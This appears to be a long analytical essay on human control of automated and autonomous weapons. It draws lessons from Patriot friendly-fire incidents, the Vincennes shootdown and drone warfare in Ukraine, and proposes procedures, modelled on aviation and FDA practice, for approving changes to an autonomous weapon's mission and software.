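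The Army had also substantially changed how it used the weapon. Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours in each place. In the Gulf it stayed in one place, ran around the clock and faced missiles more than twice as fast as those aircraft. The only endurance test GAO mentions took place after the war. Once the batteries were deployed, the people who understood the drift were in Alabama, far from those in Saudi Arabia who could restart the computer.

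A correct clock would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it might not have saved the soldiers. In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) cites a long-running dispute over how often Patriots stopped Scuds in that war.

### Two friendly aircraft, 2003

Hawley thinks the Army was far too pleased with the Patriot's automatic mode after the Gulf War. The Army then cut crews' training and experience. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had argued against relying on the mode, so his account is partly a defence of his own warning. But he also led the Army's study of its Patriot operators after 2003, and the official inquiries support much of what he writes.

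Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base, killing both airmen. The crew's display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The aircraft's identification system had not answered the Patriot's electronic challenge.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists the conditions that led them to the wrong decision:

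- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have, so an ordinary descent could match them.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the aircraft around them.
- Nobody had loaded one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.
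- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.

The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. On this account, a person decided to launch, but that decision was a weak check on the system because nearly everything the crew knew about the target came from it.

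Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile without hurting anyone, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. About a week after the F-16 incident, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The first available launcher then fired automatically. With no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

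According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to get ready, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. This is a reconstruction of the officer's state of mind, but the command was flawed regardless, because the same order that meant "prepare" in the other mode meant "fire" in automatic mode. A human had intervened, as the Geneva drafts would require for a change to mission parameters, without knowingly approving an attack. A separate command to fire that named the target would have been safer than a general change of launcher status.

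An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The case is a fairly clear example of a supervisor taking the blame for a design that other people chose.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot's missile defence in 2003 to be a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft also made about 41,000 flights in the same airspace, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

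Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, a rate of about one in 20,000, but those two were 18 percent of the eleven targets they fired at. That share was high because real threats were so rare, which is also why run-time monitors can raise mostly false alarms. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been few friendly aircraft to hit.

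The Defense Science Board criticised an operating method that was largely automatic and left batteries poorly connected to other air defences. The Board also reported that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the problem. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

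The Board's remedy was to give operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that this is enough. He says people are very poor at supervising automation and thinks it may be unreasonable to expect them to supervise such a complex system reliably. The general who asked for his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that a badly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules on human control. The experiments on automation bias also support his doubts about human supervision.

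These views are compatible only if the extra control comes with much better training. After 2003 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and taught crews to question its classifications, but it did not lengthen their training by much. By 2017 Hawley was still seeing similar mistakes in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

Stricter approval also had a drawback. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. Hawley thinks the rule effectively removed the Patriot from combat, and that it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas the Patriots were defending.

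### The *Vincennes*: correct data and a poor display

In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down a climbing Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* makes a good case that the display of the ship's combat system, Aegis, was partly to blame, although the incident is usually described as people misreading a working machine.

Aegis did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of such equipment, argued in the 1970s for an indicator but lost. Without one, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on scratch pads. They had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on the radar and the decision to fire.

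Another reconstruction suggests that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number without alerting anyone, and that the old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. Somebody may also have misread a falling distance as a falling altitude. The evidence does not show which of these happened. All three explanations concern usability, and a test of whether Aegis measured altitude correctly would have found nothing wrong.

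### Ukraine: attacks that continue without a link

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts an operator off from a drone just before it strikes. A common response is the target lock, which Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment and former operator, describes in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). The operator finds and marks an object, and the drone's software then follows it and steers until impact, even if the video and control signals fail. One drone with this feature, the Hornet, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal but can lose the signal in a steep dive.

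Zhluktenko argues that these weapons are not fully autonomous because the operator chooses the target. That seems right under the Geneva characterisation. But the operator cannot cancel an attack that the drone finishes without a link. If a bus pulls up beside the marked truck after the signal drops, nobody can turn the drone away. When the lock lasts a few seconds, this is much like firing a shell, and the operator's judgement is nearly up to date at impact.

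The gap in contact between operator and weapon can be longer. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had hidden in lorries. 24 Канал reported that after the drones lost their signals, they continued along programmed routes and automatically struck designated targets. Attacking air bases reduced the danger to civilians, because an air base is much less likely than a city street to fill with people while a drone is out of contact.

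Besides helping against jamming, this technology lets one operator control more drones, says Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics, which matters to a country with fewer people than its enemy. The operator would also have less attention to give each drone. Ukraine's defence ministry has described technology that automates up to 95 percent of the process of intercepting enemy drones, leaving the operator to identify the target. That percentage is a poor measure of human control, because the part left to the operator includes the most important decision.

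Armed forces can also respond to jamming by using fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that carries the signal, so there is no radio link to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The figure covers only one branch of Ukraine's forces, but it weakens the argument that jamming leaves no alternative to autonomy, because an operator with a working cable can watch and steer the drone until impact.

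Some Ukrainian drones seem able to choose targets. The Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that its Bumblebee drones use AI to recognise a target from a database, lock on and attack, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). They can work with or without a pilot, but the brigade's statement does not show how often crews fly them without one. The developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist that drones in a trial about two years earlier had found and hit targets by themselves after launch, possibly killing people, according to Шподарева's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (2026). This is one developer's account of his own field, which is weaker evidence than wreckage or flight records would be.

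### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone called a Molniya killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026) reports in The New York Times that the drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall and exploded. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

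The physical evidence for autonomy is fairly good. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer with readable object-recognition code in the wreckage. *NYT* (Meduza, 2026) adds that the drone had no antennas for contact with an operator. If so, nobody could have supervised it after launch. The findings come from one side in the war, and several of the news stories repeat the same New York Times report, so they do not independently confirm one another.

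It is less clear how much the software decided. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone towards a particular petrol station and the software chose the final target. The software was selecting a target if it chose among objects at the station, but if it only steered towards a place that people had picked, the drone was closer to a Ukrainian drone with a target lock. The code may show what the software could recognise, but not what orders the launch crew had.

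The deaths also seem to have resulted from a navigation error, since the drone failed to get round a building. An operator with a live picture might have steered it clear of the wall, but it might then have reached the petrol station and killed more people there. Supervision can correct a weapon that departs from its users' intentions, but it does little to protect civilians if those users intend to attack a civilian place.

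The type of drone does not prove that it flew autonomously either. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road* describes a Molniya hitting a moving car with a precision that suggests somebody was piloting it in real time. Three days before the Zaporizhzhia deaths, Костенко (2026) reported in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* that Russia had begun using the autonomous version there on a large scale. If that is right, there were many autonomous flights with no public account of what the software selected.

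### Software updates and failure records

Among these cases, the Patriot has the best-documented rate of wartime updates. GAO counted six changes to its software between August 1990 and February 1991, or about one a month. Each required a shutdown of at least one to two hours. GAO also identified the office that wrote and released the changes, so investigators could establish who knew about the clock error and when.

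Reports from Ukraine are much vaguer. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* describes how fast battlefield technology changes as a whole, including airframes, radios and tactics as well as targeting software. An individual program could change much more often. 24 Канал describes what the drones can do, but not who approves a new version or whether units count the attacks in which a drone's lock ends up on the wrong object. Units may well keep such records and have good reasons not to publish them.

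The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a targeting module, the TFL-1, that fits several types of drone. This makes updates harder to approve, because the same software could lock onto targets reliably from a slow, steady drone but badly from a fast one that vibrates. Whoever approves an update would need results for each type of drone that carries the module.

Modern drone warfare should produce enough flights to learn from. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launches up to ten Molniyas a day around Zaporizhzhia. At that rate, a unit would have about 900 outcomes in three months. If it checked all of them and found no wrong attacks, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.33 percent. A unit that updated its software every week would have only 70 outcomes per version, and the bound would be about 4 percent. Both bounds assume that someone can find out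 what each drone hit.

### What incident records leave out

Investigators usually begin work after a disaster, and they can study only what the armed forces recorded and will release. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified. Even with access to classified material, the Board often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the shootdowns. In the Dhahran case, the most useful measurements came from Israel because American commanders had not used their recorders.

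An investigation's findings also depend on who conducts it. *Machine Failing* argues that boards of inquiry consist mostly of military operators who prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. The official *Vincennes* report refers to the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. *Machine Failing* is not neutral either, since it sets out to show that software development causes accidents, but the omission is still striking. Who the victims are probably matters too. Two allied governments wanted to know why the Tornado's crew had died, and they shared evidence. When civilians are killed deep in enemy territory, there may be nobody with both the access and the motive to investigate.

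Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all uses, and the rate varies greatly with what is counted as a use. *Machine Failing* puts friendly-fire incidents at 25 percent of the Patriot's 12 engagements in 2003, but that includes the F-16 incident, in which no Patriot fired. Without it, the rate is 18 percent of 11 engagements, or about 0.005 percent of coalition flights in the same month. There is no reliable count of the autonomous Molniya's flights, so we cannot tell from the Zaporizhzhia strike whether such drones kill the wrong people more or less often than piloted ones.

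Near misses could provide some of the missing information, but armed forces may not act on them. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of Patriots nearly attacking friendly aircraft in 1991. Because nothing worse happened, the Army became more confident in the automatic mode.

Successful supervision is the hardest thing to find in these records, because an operator who cancels a doubtful attack often leaves nothing to investigate. The American crew that steered a missile away from a Serbian church in 1999 did leave a videotape. In a hypothetical example, two armies each shoot down two friendly aircraft in a year. Operators in the first army also cancel 18 attacks on friendly aircraft, so supervision prevents 90 percent of the wrong attacks. Operators in the second army cancel none, because their weapon makes only two mistakes. Yet each army's archive would contain two inquiries, both about a supervisor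 who failed.

Armed forces could tell these situations apart by recording every attack that a supervisor cancels, along with the reason, and later finding out what the target was. They would also have to count cancelled attacks on real enemy missiles, because supervision adds those mistakes.

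## How a change to a mission could be approved

The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 had the authority to do so, but nobody had to state what the order would let the weapon do. An approval procedure should require people to state this before a change takes effect. It could have eight steps, some of which armed forces and regulators already use.

| Step | What happens | Tried or only proposed? |
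|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the need | A person or the weapon notices that the mission no longer fits the situation | People do this routinely; a weapon that checks its planners' assumptions is mostly a proposal |
| 2. State the change | The requester sets out the old limit, the new limit and the reason | Makers of medical devices do this; a standard form for weapon missions is a proposal |
| 3. Classify it | Fixed tests show whether the change is substantial | Device and aircraft regulators have such tests; tests for a single mission are a proposal |
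| 4. Send it to someone with authority | The operator forwards a substantial change to the commander or a named deputy | US military practice for new targets |
| 5. Reassess legality and reliability | Advisers estimate civilian harm again, and technical staff check whether the test results still apply | The legal half is US practice; the technical half, during a mission, is a proposal |
| 6. Approve, refuse or narrow | The commander decides and sets conditions | US military practice |
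| 7. Confirm receipt | The weapon sends back the limits it now holds | Commanders have long checked that people understood their orders; a full read-back from an autonomous weapon is a proposal |
| 8. Record the decision | Staff keep the request, the evidence and the answer | Medical practice, and part of Australia's stated system for controlling weapons |

The closest working model for approving a change to a mission is dynamic targeting, the US procedure for targets that turn up during an operation. Cherry and Johnson describe it in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Units find and track the target, check that it is a lawful military objective, choose a weapon, estimate the civilian harm and ask the responsible commander for approval. They can do several of these steps at once to save time, but the legal standard is the same as for a target chosen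 in advance. Even for a planned target, the commander's approval stands only while the attack remains proportionate.

Cherry and Johnson, both serving US officers when they wrote, conclude that this procedure and other American rules give commanders enough control over autonomous weapons. They rely on military doctrine, which describes what units are supposed to do but not how well they do it. Dynamic targeting also depends on people learning about each new target before the attack. The patrol's onboard software identifies radar vehicles, so no individual vehicle inside the box would go through the procedure. The procedure may apply only to a request to widen the patrol's limits.

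### Tests for a substantial change

Aviation regulators have had to distinguish minor changes from major ones for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration classes a change to an aircraft's design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. Any other change is major. Because the classification depends on a change's effect, a change to a small part can be major.

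A change to a weapon's mission matters most when it affects who might be harmed or whether the earlier evidence still applies. Six tests would detect most of these effects.

| Test | Example on the patrol | What could go ahead without a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| New target type | Missile launchers join the list | Nothing |
| New area, or civilians in the old one | The box moves, or refugees enter it | A move onto ground that the commander has already assessed for this mission |
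| Longer duration | The search lasts an extra hour | Extra flying time to get home, without attacks |
| More attacks | The limit rises from four to five | Nothing |
| Leaving the operating envelope | The aircraft meet a kind of jamming that nobody tested | Holding fire or flying home |
| Altered target-recognition software | The software accepts weaker matches | A version that staff have tested and approved for this mission |

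Changes that only restrict the weapon should not have to wait for approval. An operator who learns of a ceasefire should be able to recall the aircraft at once and explain afterwards. A recall could endanger troops who are relying on the patrol to destroy a radar. But unlike a strike, an unnecessary recall can usually be reversed.

People who want a change have a reason to call it minor. Software can apply some of the tests instead, by comparing coordinates, times, attack limits and version numbers with the original order. It cannot reliably detect whether civilians are in a new area, so adding one should count as a substantial change unless a person has already assessed the area.

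### A limit on the total change

Suppose the operator may enlarge the box's area by up to 5 percent without asking. If each enlargement is measured from the previous box, ten enlargements of 5 percent make the area 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times its original size. If the 5 percent is measured from the box the commander originally approved, the operator can add only 5 percent in total before having to ask.

Separate limits on area and time can also allow a large combined increase, even when neither change looks large by itself. The patrol's original mission covers 100 square kilometres for two hours, or 200 square-kilometre-hours. Adding 20 percent to the area and 25 percent to the time raises that to 300, an increase of 50 percent. If civilian radars that resemble the target are spread evenly and appear and disappear at a steady rate, the aircraft will have about 50 percent more chances to attack one.

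A combined limit would deal with both problems. Let *A*₀ and *T*₀ be the area and duration that the commander approved, *A* all the ground on which the weapon has had permission to attack since launch, and *T* the new duration. The change needs approval once

(*A*/*A*₀) × (*T*/*T*₀) > 1 + *c*,

where *c* is the growth that the commander is willing to accept. Counting all the ground since launch matters because a box can move without growing. If the patrol's box drifts 200 metres east every ten minutes, *A* rises by 2 percent with each move. With *c* at 10 percent, the first five moves use up the allowance and the sixth, an hour into the mission, needs approval.

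This sum does not reflect what is on the ground. A 1 percent enlargement that adds a clinic to the area would pass easily, so the combined limit can only supplement the six tests. Choosing *c* also requires judgement, and no armed force is known to have tried such a limit on a weapon's mission.

There is more experience with software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI medical devices whose makers want to keep improving them, and its guidance on these changes recommends testing each modified device against both the original and the last modified version (FDA, 2024). The two comparisons catch different problems. Suppose the patrol's first software mistakes 2 percent of civilian radars for military ones, the second version 1 percent and the third 1.8 percent. The third is still better than the original, but it makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the version it would replace.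 If the error rate instead rose by 0.1 percentage points with every update, only the comparison with the original would show the total increase.

The process also needs a rule for when the starting point can move. For one common type of device application, the FDA lets a modified device serve as the standard of comparison for later ones only after the agency has cleared it in a new submission. Similarly, the patrol's starting point would move only when the commander reassesses the whole mission, not when the commander agrees to another 300 metres.

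The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a safety analysis done before a system was changed. Boeing fitted the aircraft with software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. An early safety analysis gave the limit of each movement as 0.6 degrees, but after flight tests Boeing raised it to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speed. People who relied on the early analysis were therefore judging a much weaker system than the one that flew. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people, though there were other causes, including reliance on a single sensor.

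### A request to cross the road

Suppose the patrol has been searching for fifty minutes and has made one attack. An aircraft picks up a matching radar signal from somewhere beyond the eastern edge of the box. The aircraft is not allowed to leave the box, so its software sends the operator a request to move that edge 5 km east. A road runs past a village 4 km beyond the current edge.

Stating the change in full already helps. The box would grow from 100 to 150 square kilometres for the remaining seventy minutes, with three attacks left. The reason is one signal, probably about 3 km away. The software's request is for 5 km because a single aircraft can measure a signal's direction much better than its distance.

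The request is substantial because the new area has civilians in it and the commander has never assessed it. The operator therefore cannot approve the request and forwards it to the commander. Meanwhile, the aircraft keep searching the original box, where the original approval still applies.

The legal adviser looks first at the road. Suppose it carries 120 vehicles an hour at 60 km/h, which puts an average of two vehicles on each kilometre. If a strike beside the road would endanger everyone on a 200-metre stretch, there will be 0.4 vehicles in danger on average. If the traffic is random, the chance that at least one vehicle is there at impact is

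1 − *e*^(−0.4) ≈ 33 percent.

At night, with a tenth of the traffic, it would be about 4 percent. Checking before the dive that the road is clear is not enough, because a car at that speed travels 333 metres in the twenty seconds before impact.

The technical staff worry instead about the signature library. The testers flew over open desert, and nobody has checked the library against whatever transmits near the village, which might include a weather radar at an airstrip. A match near the village is therefore weaker evidence of a target than the same match in the desert.

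The commander can also ask whether the patrol needs the full 5 km. Two aircraft at opposite ends of the eastern edge, 8 km apart, can each take a bearing on the signal. The bearings cross 3.1 km outside the box. An error of one degree shifts each line by about 90 metres there, so the position is accurate enough for planning. The commander refuses the original request and approves a corridor 3.5 km long and 2 km wide, which adds 7 square kilometres instead of 50 and ends 500 metres short of the road. The permission lasts twenty minutes and covers one attack, which the operator must approve after looking at an image of the target.

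The radar vehicle might drive towards the road before the attack. Stumborg and colleagues ask, as one of their 565 questions, whether a weapon can still engage a target that leaves the area where somebody verified it. Here the answer should be no, because the commander excluded the road on purpose.

Each aircraft then sends back its current limits, and the operator's display shows them on a map. A simple "received" would not reveal that somebody had typed 35 km instead of 3.5. If one aircraft does not reply, this does little harm, because an aircraft that missed the message still has the old, smaller box. A missed message would be much worse if the commander had been removing a target type, because the aircraft might go on attacking targets of that type. An order that narrows a mission therefore needs more careful confirmation than one that widens it. When an aircraft cannot receive messages,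 the best protection is a permission to attack that expires unless somebody renews it.

Finally, staff record the original request as well as the narrower approval, so they can see if the software repeatedly requests 5 km when 3.5 km would be enough.

These steps might take ten or fifteen minutes, and the radar vehicle may have gone by then. If the radar were guiding missiles at friendly aircraft, destroying it quickly would matter more, and the commander might accept a greater risk to the road. The commander would then need to decide quickly, but the urgency would not make the operator or the software a suitable substitute.

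### Deciding during the mission, beforehand or not at all

A decision made during the mission can use the latest information, but it needs a working link and a commander with time to think. It can also be wrong. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reports that about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

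From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan began doing some of the work earlier. For example, planners studied normal civilian life in an area so that troops would not mistake it for hostile activity. CNA found that such measures seemed to reduce civilian casualties without making missions less effective. This is a good argument for preparing more thoroughly, but it is weaker evidence that preparation can replace a decision during the mission, because people still made the final decisions in those operations.

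Commanders can also approve options in advance, such as a second area to search if the first is empty. This works without a communications link and gives the legal adviser more time to review each option. The aircraft must be able to check each condition itself, which rules out conditions such as "if the village is empty" unless its sensors can establish that. The number of conditions must also be small. Three yes-or-no conditions produce eight combinations, which is manageable, but ten produce 1,024, too many for anyone to consider seriously before signing.

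The strictest rule would ban changes after launch. It is easy to understand and has little downside on a ten-minute flight. It would have to exempt changes that restrict the mission, or nobody could call off the aircraft during a ceasefire. It would also encourage commanders to ask for too much at the start. A planner who knows that the approved area can never grow may request 150 square kilometres, including the village, in case the patrol needs them.

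A mixture of approval methods would suit the patrol best. New target types and new recognition software should wait for the next flight, since both require work that people cannot do well in a few minutes. The commander can assess one or two likely changes of area beforehand. Any other change should require a decision when it comes up, and if no decision is possible, the patrol should do without the change.

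### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt makes the fullest proposal for approving options beforehand. Devitt starts from advance care directives, in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. An advance control directive would do something similar for a commander who will be unable to follow a weapon in real time because it acts too fast, does almost nothing for weeks or is out of contact.

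The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. They would work through possible situations in simulation, slowing down fast operations and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow each decision. The commander would then sign a document that describes the weapon, the conditions in which it may operate, its authorised missions and their limits, and the legal framework. The document would also set out the commander's aims and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records to keep. During the mission, the weapon would compare what it senses with the situations in the directive, act only as the directive allows, and send its records when contact resumes.

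For the patrol, the team might simulate a hundred evenings on the road and conclude that the aircraft may search the corridor after dark but not before. That is much better than a vague order to pursue radars "in the vicinity". Under the proposal, a commander who receives only part of the relevant information has not made a free decision and cannot bear full moral responsibility for the result, just as misleading information can undermine a patient's directive. The staff who left out the village would share the blame.

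Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have helped some patients, but that much evidence shows they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that machines are not people, that designers can limit what they do, and that a weapon will not change its mind about the agreement. This addresses only part of the problem. Patients do change their minds, but directives also fail when circumstances change in ways the document did not anticipate. Perfect obedience to an outdated document would make a weapon dangerous, whereas a doctor can at least notice that a directive no longer makes sense and talk to the family.

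The weapon would also have to recognise which of the planned situations it was in. Devitt accepts that it can be very hard to know when an AI system has become untrustworthy, and that the problem may be impossible to solve in general. If the aircraft mistook a busy evening for a quiet one, it would follow the wrong part of the directive. The safest fallback would be to hold fire whenever no planned situation clearly fits, but this would not prevent an attack if the aircraft misidentified the situation as one that did.

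The proposed contents of the directive also do not include an expiry date or a procedure for amending it after launch, and Devitt leaves the specific legal requirements and operational limits to others. A patient who signs a care directive mostly accepts risks to their own body, while a commander accepts risks for people in the village who have no say. Devitt acknowledges that commanders would not be risking their own bodies, but points to their legal liability and possible moral injury. Those risks may make commanders more careful, but they do not protect the villagers if the directive is wrong.

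Devitt also describes how a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces at Goose Green in the Falklands War. Human subordinates can depart from a bad plan, but a directive would forbid a weapon from doing so. The directive is therefore most promising for narrow tasks with few surprises. It has not been tried on a weapon, but a state could adopt one part of it now by refusing to launch any autonomous weapon on a mission that nobody has been willing to write down in this much detail.

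### When nobody answers

If the commander does not answer the request within five minutes, the software could treat silence as consent. This would avoid delaying the mission, but silence is most likely when the commander is overwhelmed or the link has failed, which may also be when a change is most dangerous.

Suppose four in five requests to change a mission arrive in calm periods, when the commander answers 95 percent of them and would refuse 10 percent. The rest arrive in a crisis, when the commander answers only 40 percent and would refuse half. Overall, 16 percent of requests go unanswered. The commander would have refused 40 percent of those, compared with 18 percent of all requests. A rule that treats silence as consent would therefore approve changes that the commander was more likely than usual to refuse. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever crises make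 people both less likely to answer in time and more likely to refuse.

Treating silence as consent would also give an enemy a reason to jam the link, and nobody would have actually made the decision. The FDA is stricter with medical devices. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials explained that a maker can establish a plan for future changes only through a type of submission on which the agency makes an affirmative decision.

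What the weapon should do without an answer depends on why one was needed. If the patrol asked to cover a larger area, it should continue within the area already approved, where the approval is still valid. If it reported that refugees had entered the approved area, the approval has lost its basis and the aircraft should hold fire. Stumborg and colleagues suggest two related features for long missions: target selections that expire, so that an operator has to verify new ones, and a check just before an attack that compares planning assumptions with sensed conditions and stops the attack if they differ. They present both as questions for buyers and commanders to ask, and do not report trials of either.

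Naming a deputy before launch would reduce the number of unanswered requests. The deputy needs the commander's map and legal advice as well as the authority to approve changes. Without the map and advice, the deputy's answers will be quicker but worse than the commander's.

Automatic missile defence follows the same rule. The crew approves the shots in advance by switching on the automatic mode, so the system sends no later request that could go unanswered.

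### Updates and learning between flights

A commander can judge a new box in ten minutes, but not a new version of the recognition software. The FDA's predetermined change control plans are a better model for approving software updates. A 2022 law lets the agency approve such a plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application each time. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

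The plan has to be specific. The FDA recommends that it cover a limited number of changes that the maker can test against pass marks set in advance, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a version fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not release the version. The impact assessment covers the changes individually and together. Changing the plan will generally require a new review, so a maker cannot avoid the limits by rewriting them.

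A plan for the patrol might allow engineers to retrain the software on new recordings of the same enemy radars, provided that the retrained version mistakes no more than 1 percent of a fixed set of civilian radars for military ones. Adding missile launchers would fall outside the plan, and so would raising the limit to 2 percent because a promising version had narrowly failed.

The fixed pass marks, the bounded list of changes and the comparison with the original carry over easily to war, but the conditions that make the system work in medicine are harder to reproduce. An enemy who discovers what the software looks for will make a bus look like a target, whereas tumours do not change their appearance to fool a scanner. Doctors can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right. The FDA is also independent of the companies it regulates, and can take legal action, including seizure, if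 a maker departs from its plan. A defence ministry usually buys the weapon, uses it and approves its changes, so the reviewers should at least report to someone other than the commander who wants the update.

The simplest precaution is to freeze the software during a flight. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI medical devices then on the American market were similarly "locked", so their algorithms could not change in use. The FDA is willing to consider plans under which software updates itself, and suggests that makers limit what it can change. Armed forces have less reason to allow self-updating software, because the enemy can supply some of the data a weapon would learn from. The patrol's aircraft can instead record unfamiliar signals for engineers to identify after the flight, before they retrain the software, but every aircraft will repeat a known mistake until the next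 version is ready.

The FDA also asks makers whether a change will be the same on every device or vary between sites. Local versions could help the patrol, since radars on the coast differ from those in the desert. But if fifty patrols each used a different version, they would produce very little evidence about any one version, and an aircraft moved from the desert to the coast would need different software. Two or three approved regional versions would be easier to manage.

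Engineers can then release the new version in stages, as software companies do. Suppose two of the fifty patrols use it for a week, each flying one mission a day. Those 14 missions have a 77 percent chance of revealing a fault that appears on 10 percent of missions, but only a 13 percent chance of revealing one that appears on 1 percent. A staged release will therefore probably catch frequent faults, and it limits how many patrols have them, but it provides little assurance about rare ones. The people below the first two patrols also bear the risk for everyone else, so the first stage should be flown without weapon release and the second over empty ground.

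Staff need a way to restore the old version if the new one performs badly. In *MHRA's Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices (2023)*, British, American and Canadian regulators jointly call for ways to detect a change that fails its performance criteria and to revert or stop it. For the patrol, staff would need to restore the old program, signature library and match threshold together, because the old program might misread a new library. The enemy may also have learned to fool the old version, so staff should check that its approval still fits current conditions and ground the aircraft if it does not.

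People can die if a careful procedure takes too long, as happened at Dhahran, where the correction arrived late. Engineers should therefore issue a warning before the correction is ready. If they find that the patrol's software confuses weather radars with military ones, they can tell every unit within the hour to keep away from airfields, and then take the time they need to test the correction.
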